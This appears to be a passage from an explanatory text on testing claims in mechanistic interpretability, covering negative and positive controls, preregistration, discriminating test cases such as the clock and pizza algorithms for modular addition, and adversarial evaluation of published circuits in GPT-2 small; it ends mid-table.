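The claim "this head tracks the subject", made about a head in GPT-2 small, is ambiguous. "Tracks" could mean that the head attends to the subject, that its output contains information about the subject, or that it changes what the model predicts. "The subject" could be the giver, the repeated name or the name that came last. The table shows four versions of the claim, with illustrative thresholds.

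| Claim | Results it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The head tracks the subject. | None | Almost anything |
| At the final token of IOI prompts, the head attends more to the giver's name before "gave" than to any other token. | A different token gets the most attention. | The head may have no effect on the output. |
| Replacing the head's output at that token with its average lowers the logit difference by at least 0.5 on 90% of IOI prompts. | The logit difference hardly changes, or changes on too few prompts. | The head may help for another reason, such as detecting repeated names. |
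| The head's output at that token marks the giver's name as the one to avoid. | Those that favour the rivals in the next table | The head may work differently on other kinds of text. |

The last version needs prompts on which the giver, the repeated name and the most recent name come apart. Here is one pair:

A. "John and Mary went to the store. John, who liked Mary, gave a drink to"

B. "John and Mary went to the store. Mary, who liked John, gave a drink to"

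Both names occur twice in each prompt, and their first occurrences are in the same places in A and B. The experimenter runs the model on A, replaces the head's output at the final token with its output from B, and measures how the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" changes.

| What the head marks as the name to avoid | In A | In B | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giver | John | Mary | Falls |
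| Any repeated name | Both | Both | No change |
| The most recent name | Mary | John | Rises |

The researcher might require a fall of at least 0.5 on at least 90% of 200 such pairs, with a variety of names. Counting pairs instead of averaging over them prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. If the claim fails, the ablation result in the third version still stands. The head would matter to the task, but not because it marks the giver.

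### A system without the mechanism

Even a precise claim needs a test that it would probably fail if it were false. Such a test is called severe. To judge severity, Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. One way to find out is to run the same test on a system that lacks the mechanism, called a negative control. Adebayo and colleagues used randomised models as negative controls, and many saliency methods failed the test.

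*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a famous negative control in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis of the time, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

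Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, a language model from Google, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaging its activations over each sentence. Although the network was untrained, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences held out from the probe's training.

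The correlations might be partly due to chance, since one test in twenty will pass a 5% threshold by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, and the probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". If so, the probe has learned about sentiment, and a researcher who reports that BERT represents sentiment is wrongly attributing the probe's learning to BERT.

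Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. The experimenter applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

They tried this with B = 20 on 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed the test.

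With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats every copy. BERT's base version has 12 layers, and a standard correction for 12 comparisons would divide the 5% by 12. No layer could then pass with fewer than 239 copies. The dead salmon study, in which uncorrected tests found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, would be a good reason to run that many. Failing the test does not show that the trained BERT has no representation of sentiment, since the words alone may already let the probe do about as well as it can.

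The claim determines which parts of a model to randomise. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. This time they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that encode the input tokens) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, so comparing this model with the fully trained one tested whether the trained layers added to it, and they had done so by the final layers.

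Méloux and colleagues call their test "a very low bar", and for some experiments it is too low to be useful. A GPT-2 small with random weights gives "Mary" and "John" similar logits, so patching one of its heads would change little, whatever that head does in the trained model. A better control for the claim about the giver is to patch the other heads of the trained model in the same way. If many of them also lower the logit difference by 0.5, the result is weak evidence for a claim about this head in particular. Even with a good control, several explanations may fit the same network equally well.

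### A system with a planted mechanism

A test can also be too strict and reject true claims. To check for this, researchers need a positive control, a network known to contain the mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers therefore build networks around a known algorithm.

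The most direct way to get a transformer with a known algorithm is to use Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the transformer's weights. However, the resulting network is unusual because most of its weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) sought more ordinary networks by training new transformers to imitate the compiled ones in both internal computation and output. They assigned each part of the algorithm to a component of the new network. During training, they made the same interchange intervention on both networks and penalised any difference in the output.

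After this training, the assigned components behaved correctly, but other components also influenced the output because training included no interventions on them. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever an intervention on an unassigned component changes the answer. They call this method strict interchange intervention training, and used it to make 86 small transformers with known circuits, including one for a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

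Gupta and colleagues tested the circuits with different ablations. Under mean ablation, only components in the planted circuit had an effect, which was the correct result. Under zero ablation, components outside the circuit also had effects, so a researcher who relied on it would have rejected a true claim about which components perform the computation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believed.

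Their training method suggests how both could be right. The second penalty stops an unassigned component from varying the output, but the component may still add a constant. Suppose it adds 5 on every input. Its mean is 5, so mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation removes the 5 and may disrupt later components. Whether the circuit is "true" depends on whether the claim covers everything the network needs or only what differs between inputs. The researcher should have settled that in the first two steps.

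Researchers can also score a method against a circuit they have planted in a model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls faithfulness "a fuzzy and unbound metric" and for this reason includes a transformer with a planted IOI circuit. Researchers can then compute precision, the share of the reported components that belong to the circuit, and recall, the share of the circuit that the method found.

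These scores can change the ranking of methods. Earlier evaluations, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. On 16 of the planted models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

Planting known algorithms in the models may have biased the comparison of methods. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until the interventions worked perfectly. Small gradients would put a method that depends on them at a disadvantage. They regard failure on their benchmark as a sign that a method won't work on large language models either, but that inference is doubtful when the failure could come from how the models were made. The planted models are also tiny and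 carry out only one algorithm each, so success on them is weak evidence about a large model that does many things at once.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Some researchers worry that fixing hypotheses early stifles exploration. Vilas and colleagues describe a "bottom-up" school of interpretability that wants to study networks without prior theories, partly because researchers who look for the concepts they expect may find them even if they aren't there. Vilas and colleagues reply that bottom-up work also has assumptions, since someone has to choose the components, inputs and interventions. That is true, but the worry remains. Researchers studying the IOI task found heads that lower the right answer's score because they were exploring, and nobody would have set out to test for such heads.

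The usual approach is to explore on one set of cases and test on another. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic scores for explanations of neurons, ran a pilot on 40 neurons. Before extending it to 400, the researchers wrote down the measure, the statistical test and the wording of three possible conclusions, and ruled out excluding any neurons afterwards. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models handle new words, also ran a pilot, which led to four hypotheses. The first required a significant result in all nine combinations of training settings, so a single exception would have refuted it. The fourth follows from the first and adds no further risk of refutation, so the number of preregistered hypotheses means little by itself.

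A paper can still include exploratory results if it labels them as exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives every analysis a status. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers fixed the thresholds before the run. For some later analyses, they wrote down only how they would interpret the result, and the pilots had no decision rule.

Fixed thresholds can also help discovery. In the study of SAE features and holonomy (a measure of curvature), the researchers set out to show that active features are associated with more holonomy in Google's Gemma model, but found the reverse. They had frozen the analysis beforehand, so they are unlikely to have steered it towards that result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to claims that missed their thresholds. One was that, late in training, a fast approximation to activation patching can run opposite to the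 measured effects.

However, splitting the data is not enough, because new prompts from the 15 IOI templates, like the old ones, cannot distinguish the repeated-name rule from the giver rule. The test set also has to include prompts of another kind.

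## Choosing cases on which rival claims disagree

The most useful case for testing rival claims is the one where their predictions differ most relative to the noise, meaning the variation in results unrelated to either claim.

### How much one case is worth

Suppose claim A predicts that a model will succeed on a fraction p of some kind of prompt, and claim B predicts a fraction q. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results under A divided by their probability under B. Each success multiplies it by p/q, and each failure by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the evidence from independent cases adds up. If A is true, one case contributes on average

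p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure is again the KL divergence, in nats, but now between the predictions of two claims instead of the outputs of a model and a circuit.

If the rivals predict success rates of 0.90 and 0.88, a case is worth

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.88) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.12) = 0.0202 − 0.0182 = 0.002

If they predict 0.95 and 0.05, it is worth

0.95 × ln(19) − 0.05 × ln(19) = 2.65

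A likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, so the number of cases needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the value of a case in nats.

| A predicts | B predicts | Nats per case | Cases for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0008 | about 5,800 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.002 | about 2,300 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.009 | about 500 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 2 |

The gap between the two claims' predictions is 0.02 in each of the first three rows, but the value of a case differs by a factor of more than ten. When both claims predict success nearly every time, results vary little by chance, so a few extra failures are informative.

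Weak cases are even less useful than the table suggests, because the predictions have to be accurate to within less than the gap between them. With predictions of 0.90 and 0.88, a success adds 0.022 nats of evidence for the first claim and a failure subtracts 0.182. If the true rate were 0.89, the gains and losses would almost exactly cancel on average, and no realistic number of cases would favour either claim for long. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Prompts from one template share its quirks, so 2,300 of them may carry much less evidence than 2,300 unrelated prompts.

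For a continuous measure such as the logit difference, suppose the rivals predict averages μ_A and μ_B and the results scatter around them in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A case is then worth

(μ_A − μ_B)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 2, reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 37 prompts when the predictions are 1 apart and 3 prompts when they are 4 apart.

In the IOI task, the repeated-name rule and the giver rule agree on ordinary prompts, so each of these prompts provides 0 nats of evidence for choosing between them. Suppose that, on prompts in which both names occur twice, the giver rule predicts a preference for the right name in 95% of cases and the repeated-name rule, which suppresses both names, predicts one in 50%. If the giver rule is true, each of these prompts provides 0.49 nats on average, and about ten should be enough. If the repeated-name rule is true, about six should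 be enough.

### Several rivals and controversial stimuli

With more than two rivals, a researcher can choose the case that should leave the least uncertainty about which of them is true. If P(i) is the current probability of rival i, a standard measure of the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ P(i) ln P(i)

Two equally probable rival claims have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Testing a case on which they predict success rates of 0.95 and 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.20, whether the model succeeds or fails. A case on which they predict 0.90 and 0.88 hardly changes it on average. In 1967, the statisticians George Box and William Hill proposed choosing experiments by the expected change in entropy, in a paper on discriminating between rival models of a mechanism.

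Vision researchers have used the same idea to compare neural networks as models of human sight. Ordinary images are often poor test cases because, as Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, even qualitatively different networks often make similar predictions about typical sets of images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead made images on which networks disagree. An image is controversial between two networks if they confidently put it in different categories. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, a person's answer can support at most one of them.

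A talk at CCN (2021), a computational neuroscience conference, described how to generate such images. Ideally, the experimenter would choose them by the expected reduction in entropy, but simpler approximations may work better in practice. If the experimenter can calculate how each network's output responds to small changes in the image, they can adjust the image step by step until the networks disagree. Otherwise, they can search by trial and error, which is slower.

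On handwritten digits and small natural images, the networks that best matched human judgments had a generative component, meaning they model what images of each category look like. Purely discriminative networks, which learn only to tell the categories apart, could not explain how people judged the ambiguous images. Human vision may combine both kinds of computation, according to an interview published by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. So even a well-chosen case on which rival claims disagree may favour a mixture of them.

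In interpretability, the rivals are claims about the network being explained. These claims are often too informal for a computer to search for inputs on which they disagree. Researchers then have to work out by hand what each claim predicts, and sometimes a formula makes this easy.

### The clock and the pizza

One such case is a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. It receives a and b, each between 0 and 58, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12 in place of 59, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

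Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on this task. Network A had constant attention, which weights the two numbers equally on every input, and Network B had ordinary attention. Both learned to place the numbers on circles. On any one circle, the embedding of a is

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs between circles.

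Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found that a network like B adds the angles of the two numbers. In this "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings and combines the products:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c. The logit of c is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

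Q_clock = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

This is largest when c is the right answer.

In Network B, attention can perform the multiplication. Network A's attention is constant, so it can't. Zhong and colleagues proposed that A averages the two embeddings instead:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle, so it usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its direction gives half the sum of the angles, and the network has to double this to get the full sum. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The absolute values also remove the sign of the factor in front. For the "pizza" algorithm, the logit is therefore approximately

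Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Both formulas give the highest logit to the same answer, but only the pizza formula has the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. The table uses a 12-hour clock with k = 1 and four pairs (a, b) that each add up to 2.

| Pair | Angle between them | Correct logit, clock | Correct logit, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
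| 1 and 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 9 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the pizza formula gives every candidate a logit of 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor is still below 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

The factor leads directly to a test of the output. For the correct answer, c = a + b and the last cosine is 1, so the correct logit should depend on a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues call their measure distance irrelevance:

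(average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs accounts for almost all the variation in the correct logit. Network A scored 0.17 and Network B scored 0.85. Taken literally, the clock formula predicts no variation, which would make the ratio undefined. But Network B's correct logits do vary, and when the researchers examined one circle at a time, the logits varied with a + b. Neither formula predicts this, and Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the last step of B's computation is imperfect.

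The averaging that produces the factor also allows a test based on gradients, which measure how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings. A pizza network uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to E_a has the same effect as the same change to E_b. In the clock formula, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The gradient for E_a points at angle w(c − b) and the one for E_b at angle w(c − a), so the cosine of the angle between them is cos w(a − b).

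Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine over many inputs. An ideal pizza network would score 100%, and by the calculation above an ideal clock network would score about 0%, because the positive and negative cosines cancel. Network A scored 99.37% and Network B scored 33.36%. A's score is strong evidence that A does not use the clock algorithm. B's score is weaker evidence that B does, because it is not close to either ideal score.

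The networks' answers cannot distinguish the rival claims, because both networks can solve the task perfectly. They use several circles with different values of k, and two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Network A's accuracy then dropped to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Network B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

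"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared both formulas with Network A's logits for every combination of a, b and c. On each of the three main circles, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. On its own, the 75% would be poor evidence for the clock, because the formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c) and have a correlation of about 0.90. The clock formula would therefore explain roughly 80% of the variance even in a perfect pizza network.

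The same comparison can favour the other rival if the researcher doesn't isolate a circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, fitted both formulas to all the logits of a network with constant attention. The clock formula did better, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason was a smaller signal at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

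−cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c)

This term helps most when a and b are opposite, which is where the pizza formula fails. If the term's weight were 0.4, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) would be 0.6 for equal inputs, 0.71 for inputs a quarter of a circle apart and 0.4 for opposite inputs. These values are much closer to the clock's constant factor than the pizza's are, which fall from 1 to 0. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the output that comes from the absolute values, the pizza formula again fitted better than the clock formula, by 0.99 to 0.85. A researcher who looked only at the complete logits could have concluded that a network that averages its inputs was a clock.

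### One algorithm or two

Whether the clock and the pizza are rivals depends on how detailed the claim is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

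The networks do something similar with their circles. Each circle gives high scores to a group of candidates that includes the right answer, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others reasonably well. Across networks trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew at about this rate, whether the networks were supposed to be clocks, pizzas or plain MLPs.

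The clock algorithm is a serious rival to the claim that the network averages its two inputs. But evidence for the pizza algorithm over the clock doesn't affect the claim that the network combines clues from several circles. A researcher should therefore decide on the level of description before choosing cases, or a result at one level may seem to refute a claim at another.

Some of the same researchers have since argued that the two networks are alike at the more detailed level too. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to the neurons associated with one circle. If a network has already added the angles by this stage, all pairs with the same sum should map to the same point, and together the pairs should form a circle. If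 it has averaged the embeddings, they should fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. After studying hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

The comparison is a good test of the two algorithms because it looks at the network just after it has combined its inputs, a step the algorithms do differently. The result counts against the clock as a description of Network B. But the scores of 0.85 against 0.17 and 33% against 99% still show that A and B behave differently, and a shared disc doesn't explain why. B may not fit either description very well.

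### Three ways to look up an answer

No formula was available for a question about much larger models, so researchers had to build the discriminating cases out of words. A model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and has to find the item that belongs with Tim. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied three ways in which it might do this:

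- **Positional:** the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the item from the fourth pair.
- **Lexical:** it looks for the pair that contains the word "Tim" and retrieves the other item.
- **Reflexive:** it already has a pointer to the word "tea" and follows it to that word in the text.

The model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer a question such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only goes backwards, so the model cannot store the connection when it processes "Tim", which comes before "tea". When it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer back to "Tim".

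On an ordinary run, all three mechanisms give the answer "tea". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention with a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They replaced the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer with its values from the second prompt.

| If the replaced values contain | The model should look for | Answer in the original prompt |
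|---|---|---|
| A position | The second pair | jam |
| The word in the question | The pair with "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim's item, as before | tea |

This works because the second prompt changes both Ann's position and her item. If it had kept the original list and only asked about Ann instead of Tim, all three mechanisms would have predicted "ale". If each mechanism worked perfectly and only one were present, a single well-chosen pair of prompts would identify it.

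The main experiments used lists of 20 groups of three items instead of four pairs. The positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the position carried over was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more important. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the requested item came first in its group, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it came in the middle of the group. The pattern held across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

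Earlier studies had mostly supported the positional mechanism. Some used only two or three groups, so nearly every group was at the beginning or end of the list, where the positional account works well. Studies with seven groups had already found that the positional account predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Longer lists provided cases where this account and its rivals clearly disagreed.

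Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of each group i:

Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. The researchers fitted the formula to the smallest Gemma model, gemma-2-2b-it, and compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities using a similarity score that is 1 for identical distributions.

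| Formula | Requested item first | Requested item last |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally probable | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Predictions based on the claim that the model uses position alone were slightly worse than guessing, because they put all the probability on one group and are often wrong in the middle of the list. The combined formula fits very well, but each distribution it predicts is the mean of 150 interventions with the same values of i_P, i_L and i_R, so it could be less accurate for individual prompts.

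The first set of prompts also had a confound, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", but "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt. The replaced values might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it, which would also produce "pie".

To test whether the intervention carries over the finished answer or a pointer to it, the researchers made new prompts in which the answer to the second prompt does not occur in the original. For example, Ann now loves cod in the second prompt. The model should output "cod" if the intervention carries over the answer, and something else if it carries over a pointer, because the original prompt has no "cod" to point to. When the researchers intervened at the usual layer in gemma-2-2b-it, the model did not output "cod". This could also have happened if the model suppressed words that are missing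 from its prompt, so they repeated the intervention one layer later, where the model should already have retrieved the answer. This time it did output "cod", so suppression is not a good explanation. For this model, the second set of prompts largely resolves the confound in the first.

### Rivals missing from the list

A discriminating case can distinguish only between the claims the researcher has listed, and all of them may be wrong. Suppose two claims predict success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, and the model succeeds on 7 cases out of 10. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 19 and each failure divides it by 19, so the ratio is 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1 in favour of the first claim. Yet if that claim were true, the model would succeed on 7 or fewer cases only about 1% of the time. The researcher should also check how well the favoured claim predicts the results, because the ratio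 only compares it with the other claim.

Networks can add modulo 59 in ways other than the clock and the pizza. Both algorithms need circular embeddings, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues met the criterion for having them. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. These networks don't affect the conclusion about Network A, but they mean that evidence against the clock in a new network is not enough to show that it uses the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found another alternative by giving an MLP the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. The network kept the two angles separate, and its representations formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, instead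 of a circle or a disc.

A case is more useful if it has possible results that none of the listed rivals predicts. When a logit can only rise or fall, one of two rivals will often seem right by default. In the lists of 20 groups, the three mechanisms and the original answer account for at most four possible answers, and any other answer shows that the list of explanations is incomplete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found many such answers when the position carried over was in the middle of the list. Most came from groups close to the position that the positional mechanism had selected, which suggested that the model represents position imprecisely there. Their formula therefore uses a bell curve. Replacing the curve with an exact position lowered the similarity score from about 0.95 to 0.85. If researchers have no rival to start from, they need to search for inputs on which the claim fails.

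## Searching for counterexamples when no rival is known

Without a rival, a researcher can't work out in advance which cases will be informative. They can still compare the explanation with the model on every available case and study the largest disagreements:

1. Score each case by how far the explanation's output is from the model's.
2. Sort the cases by score.
3. Read the worst ones and look for something they share.
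4. Turn the shared pattern into a rival claim.
5. Test the rival on new cases.

The last step matters because any ten bad cases are likely to have something in common, if only by chance.

The test cases should include some the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the model on all of those prompts and reproduce none of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Researchers can also have a language model write new cases.

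### Three circuits and a million pairs each

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso applied this approach, which they call adversarial circuit evaluation, to three published circuits. The first was the IOI circuit. The second, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The third, in a small attention-only transformer, completes a Python function's documentation (the docstring) by naming the next undescribed parameter.

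For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts, which the circuit had to complete, and 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the replacement activations for every connection outside the circuit. They paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs, and calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for each pair.

| Task | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
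|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of D would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of e^(−D). The IOI maximum would mean a probability of about one in 2.3 million, and even the mean would mean one in 170. So the averages are already poor here, and sorting the pairs mainly helps explain why.

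On the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball and the model strongly prefers "Tiffany", the right answer, but the circuit prefers "them". "Them" would suit the corrupted prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink.

### Reading the worst cases

Of the ten worst IOI pairs, six involve a kiss or a necklace and four involve a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly in the highest percentiles, but some other objects also did badly. The grouping used the same million pairs that had suggested the pattern, so it did not test the explanation on new cases.

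The list of ten also fits another explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. In every pair, the right answer is a woman's name, the giver has a man's name, and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. Components outside the circuit might carry information about gender, and overwriting it might make a woman's name less likely. The list is also weaker evidence than ten completely different pairs would be, because it contains only six different clean prompts and six different corrupted ones.

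New prompts could separate the two explanations. They would need both ordinary objects and romantic ones outside the original eight, such as a rose or a love letter, and the gender of the names would have to vary independently of the object. If romance is the cause, results should be worse for the romantic objects whatever the names are. If gender is the cause, results should change when the genders of the names change, even with the same object.

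In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit predicted "file" in all seven, although that parameter is not in the clean prompt. Something outside the circuit must therefore influence which parameter the model names. But every corrupted prompt appears in 1,000 pairs, so a single odd prompt can account for most of the worst ones. Reading only the worst pair for each corrupted prompt would avoid this. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no clear explanation for the docstring failures that they could confirm statistically.

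The greater-than circuit failed in a more predictable way. Its worst pairs combine a high year such as 1694, which allows five completions, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed numbers, and the ablation made the circuit follow the corrupted prompt entirely, the divergence would be

ln(98/5) = 2.98

The actual maximum of 5.31 is higher, so this explains which pairs are worst but not how bad they are. The circuit's top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

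### Which corrupted prompts to allow

The original tests of these circuits restricted the corrupted prompts. In the IOI task, for example, the corrupted prompt had to have the same place and object as the clean prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination. They argue that the claimed mechanism finds and suppresses names without using the place or the object, that the task doesn't require either, and that all the prompts still follow the same template.

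One objection is that the IOI circuit is a claim about how the model chooses between names. A component that carries the object may well affect other words, and KL divergence counts changes in the probability of every word in the vocabulary. Free mixing therefore tests the broader claim that nothing outside the circuit affects the output. The paper's appendix repeats the evaluation with the original restrictions, which make a large difference to the result.

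| Task | Mean, mixed freely | Mean, matched | Maximum, mixed freely | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

Most of the average divergence therefore came from the mixing. The greater-than circuit does well on matched pairs, even in the worst case. The IOI circuit is a better example of an average that hides failures, because its mean on matched pairs is low but its maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above that mean.

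The circuit also fails differently on the worst of the matched IOI pairs. In all ten that the appendix lists, its top answer is the giver's name, the mistake that the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to prevent. Only three of the ten right answers are women's names, so the gender pattern no longer holds. But eight of the ten pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and since both prompts in a pair have the same object, a clash between objects can't be the reason. This makes the romantic explanation more plausible.

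Another possible explanation is that the published circuit fits one template less well. All ten matched prompts say that the two people "had a lot of fun at" a place, while the ten worst mixed prompts say that they "went to" one. In their study of circuit variance, Wu and colleagues found separate circuits for different templates in subject–verb agreement, and they saw the same dependence on the template in IOI prompts.

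The source of the replacement activations can even change which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues edited reference circuits to produce alternatives of equal size, then compared the circuits' faithfulness scores with how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out prompts. The worse circuit sometimes scored higher, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. For IOI, misrankings involving the reference circuit were more frequent under mean ablation (33.9%) than under zero ablation (3.9%). A researcher who finds a bad case should therefore check whether it remains bad under another reasonable ablation before looking for a missing mechanism.

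### How many samples are enough

A sample can miss the worst prompts, so it is useful to know what a sample of a given size can establish. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a result about percentiles. The 95th percentile is the score that 95% of cases don't exceed. To get an upper limit for percentile p (written as a fraction, such as 0.95), draw n independent cases, sort their scores from low to high, and take the score at position

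k = (p + ε)n, rounded up

where ε is a safety margin. This score is too low only if at least k of the n cases came from below the true percentile. Each case does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that the limit holds:

P(limit holds) = P(fewer than k of n cases fall below the percentile)

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples needed |
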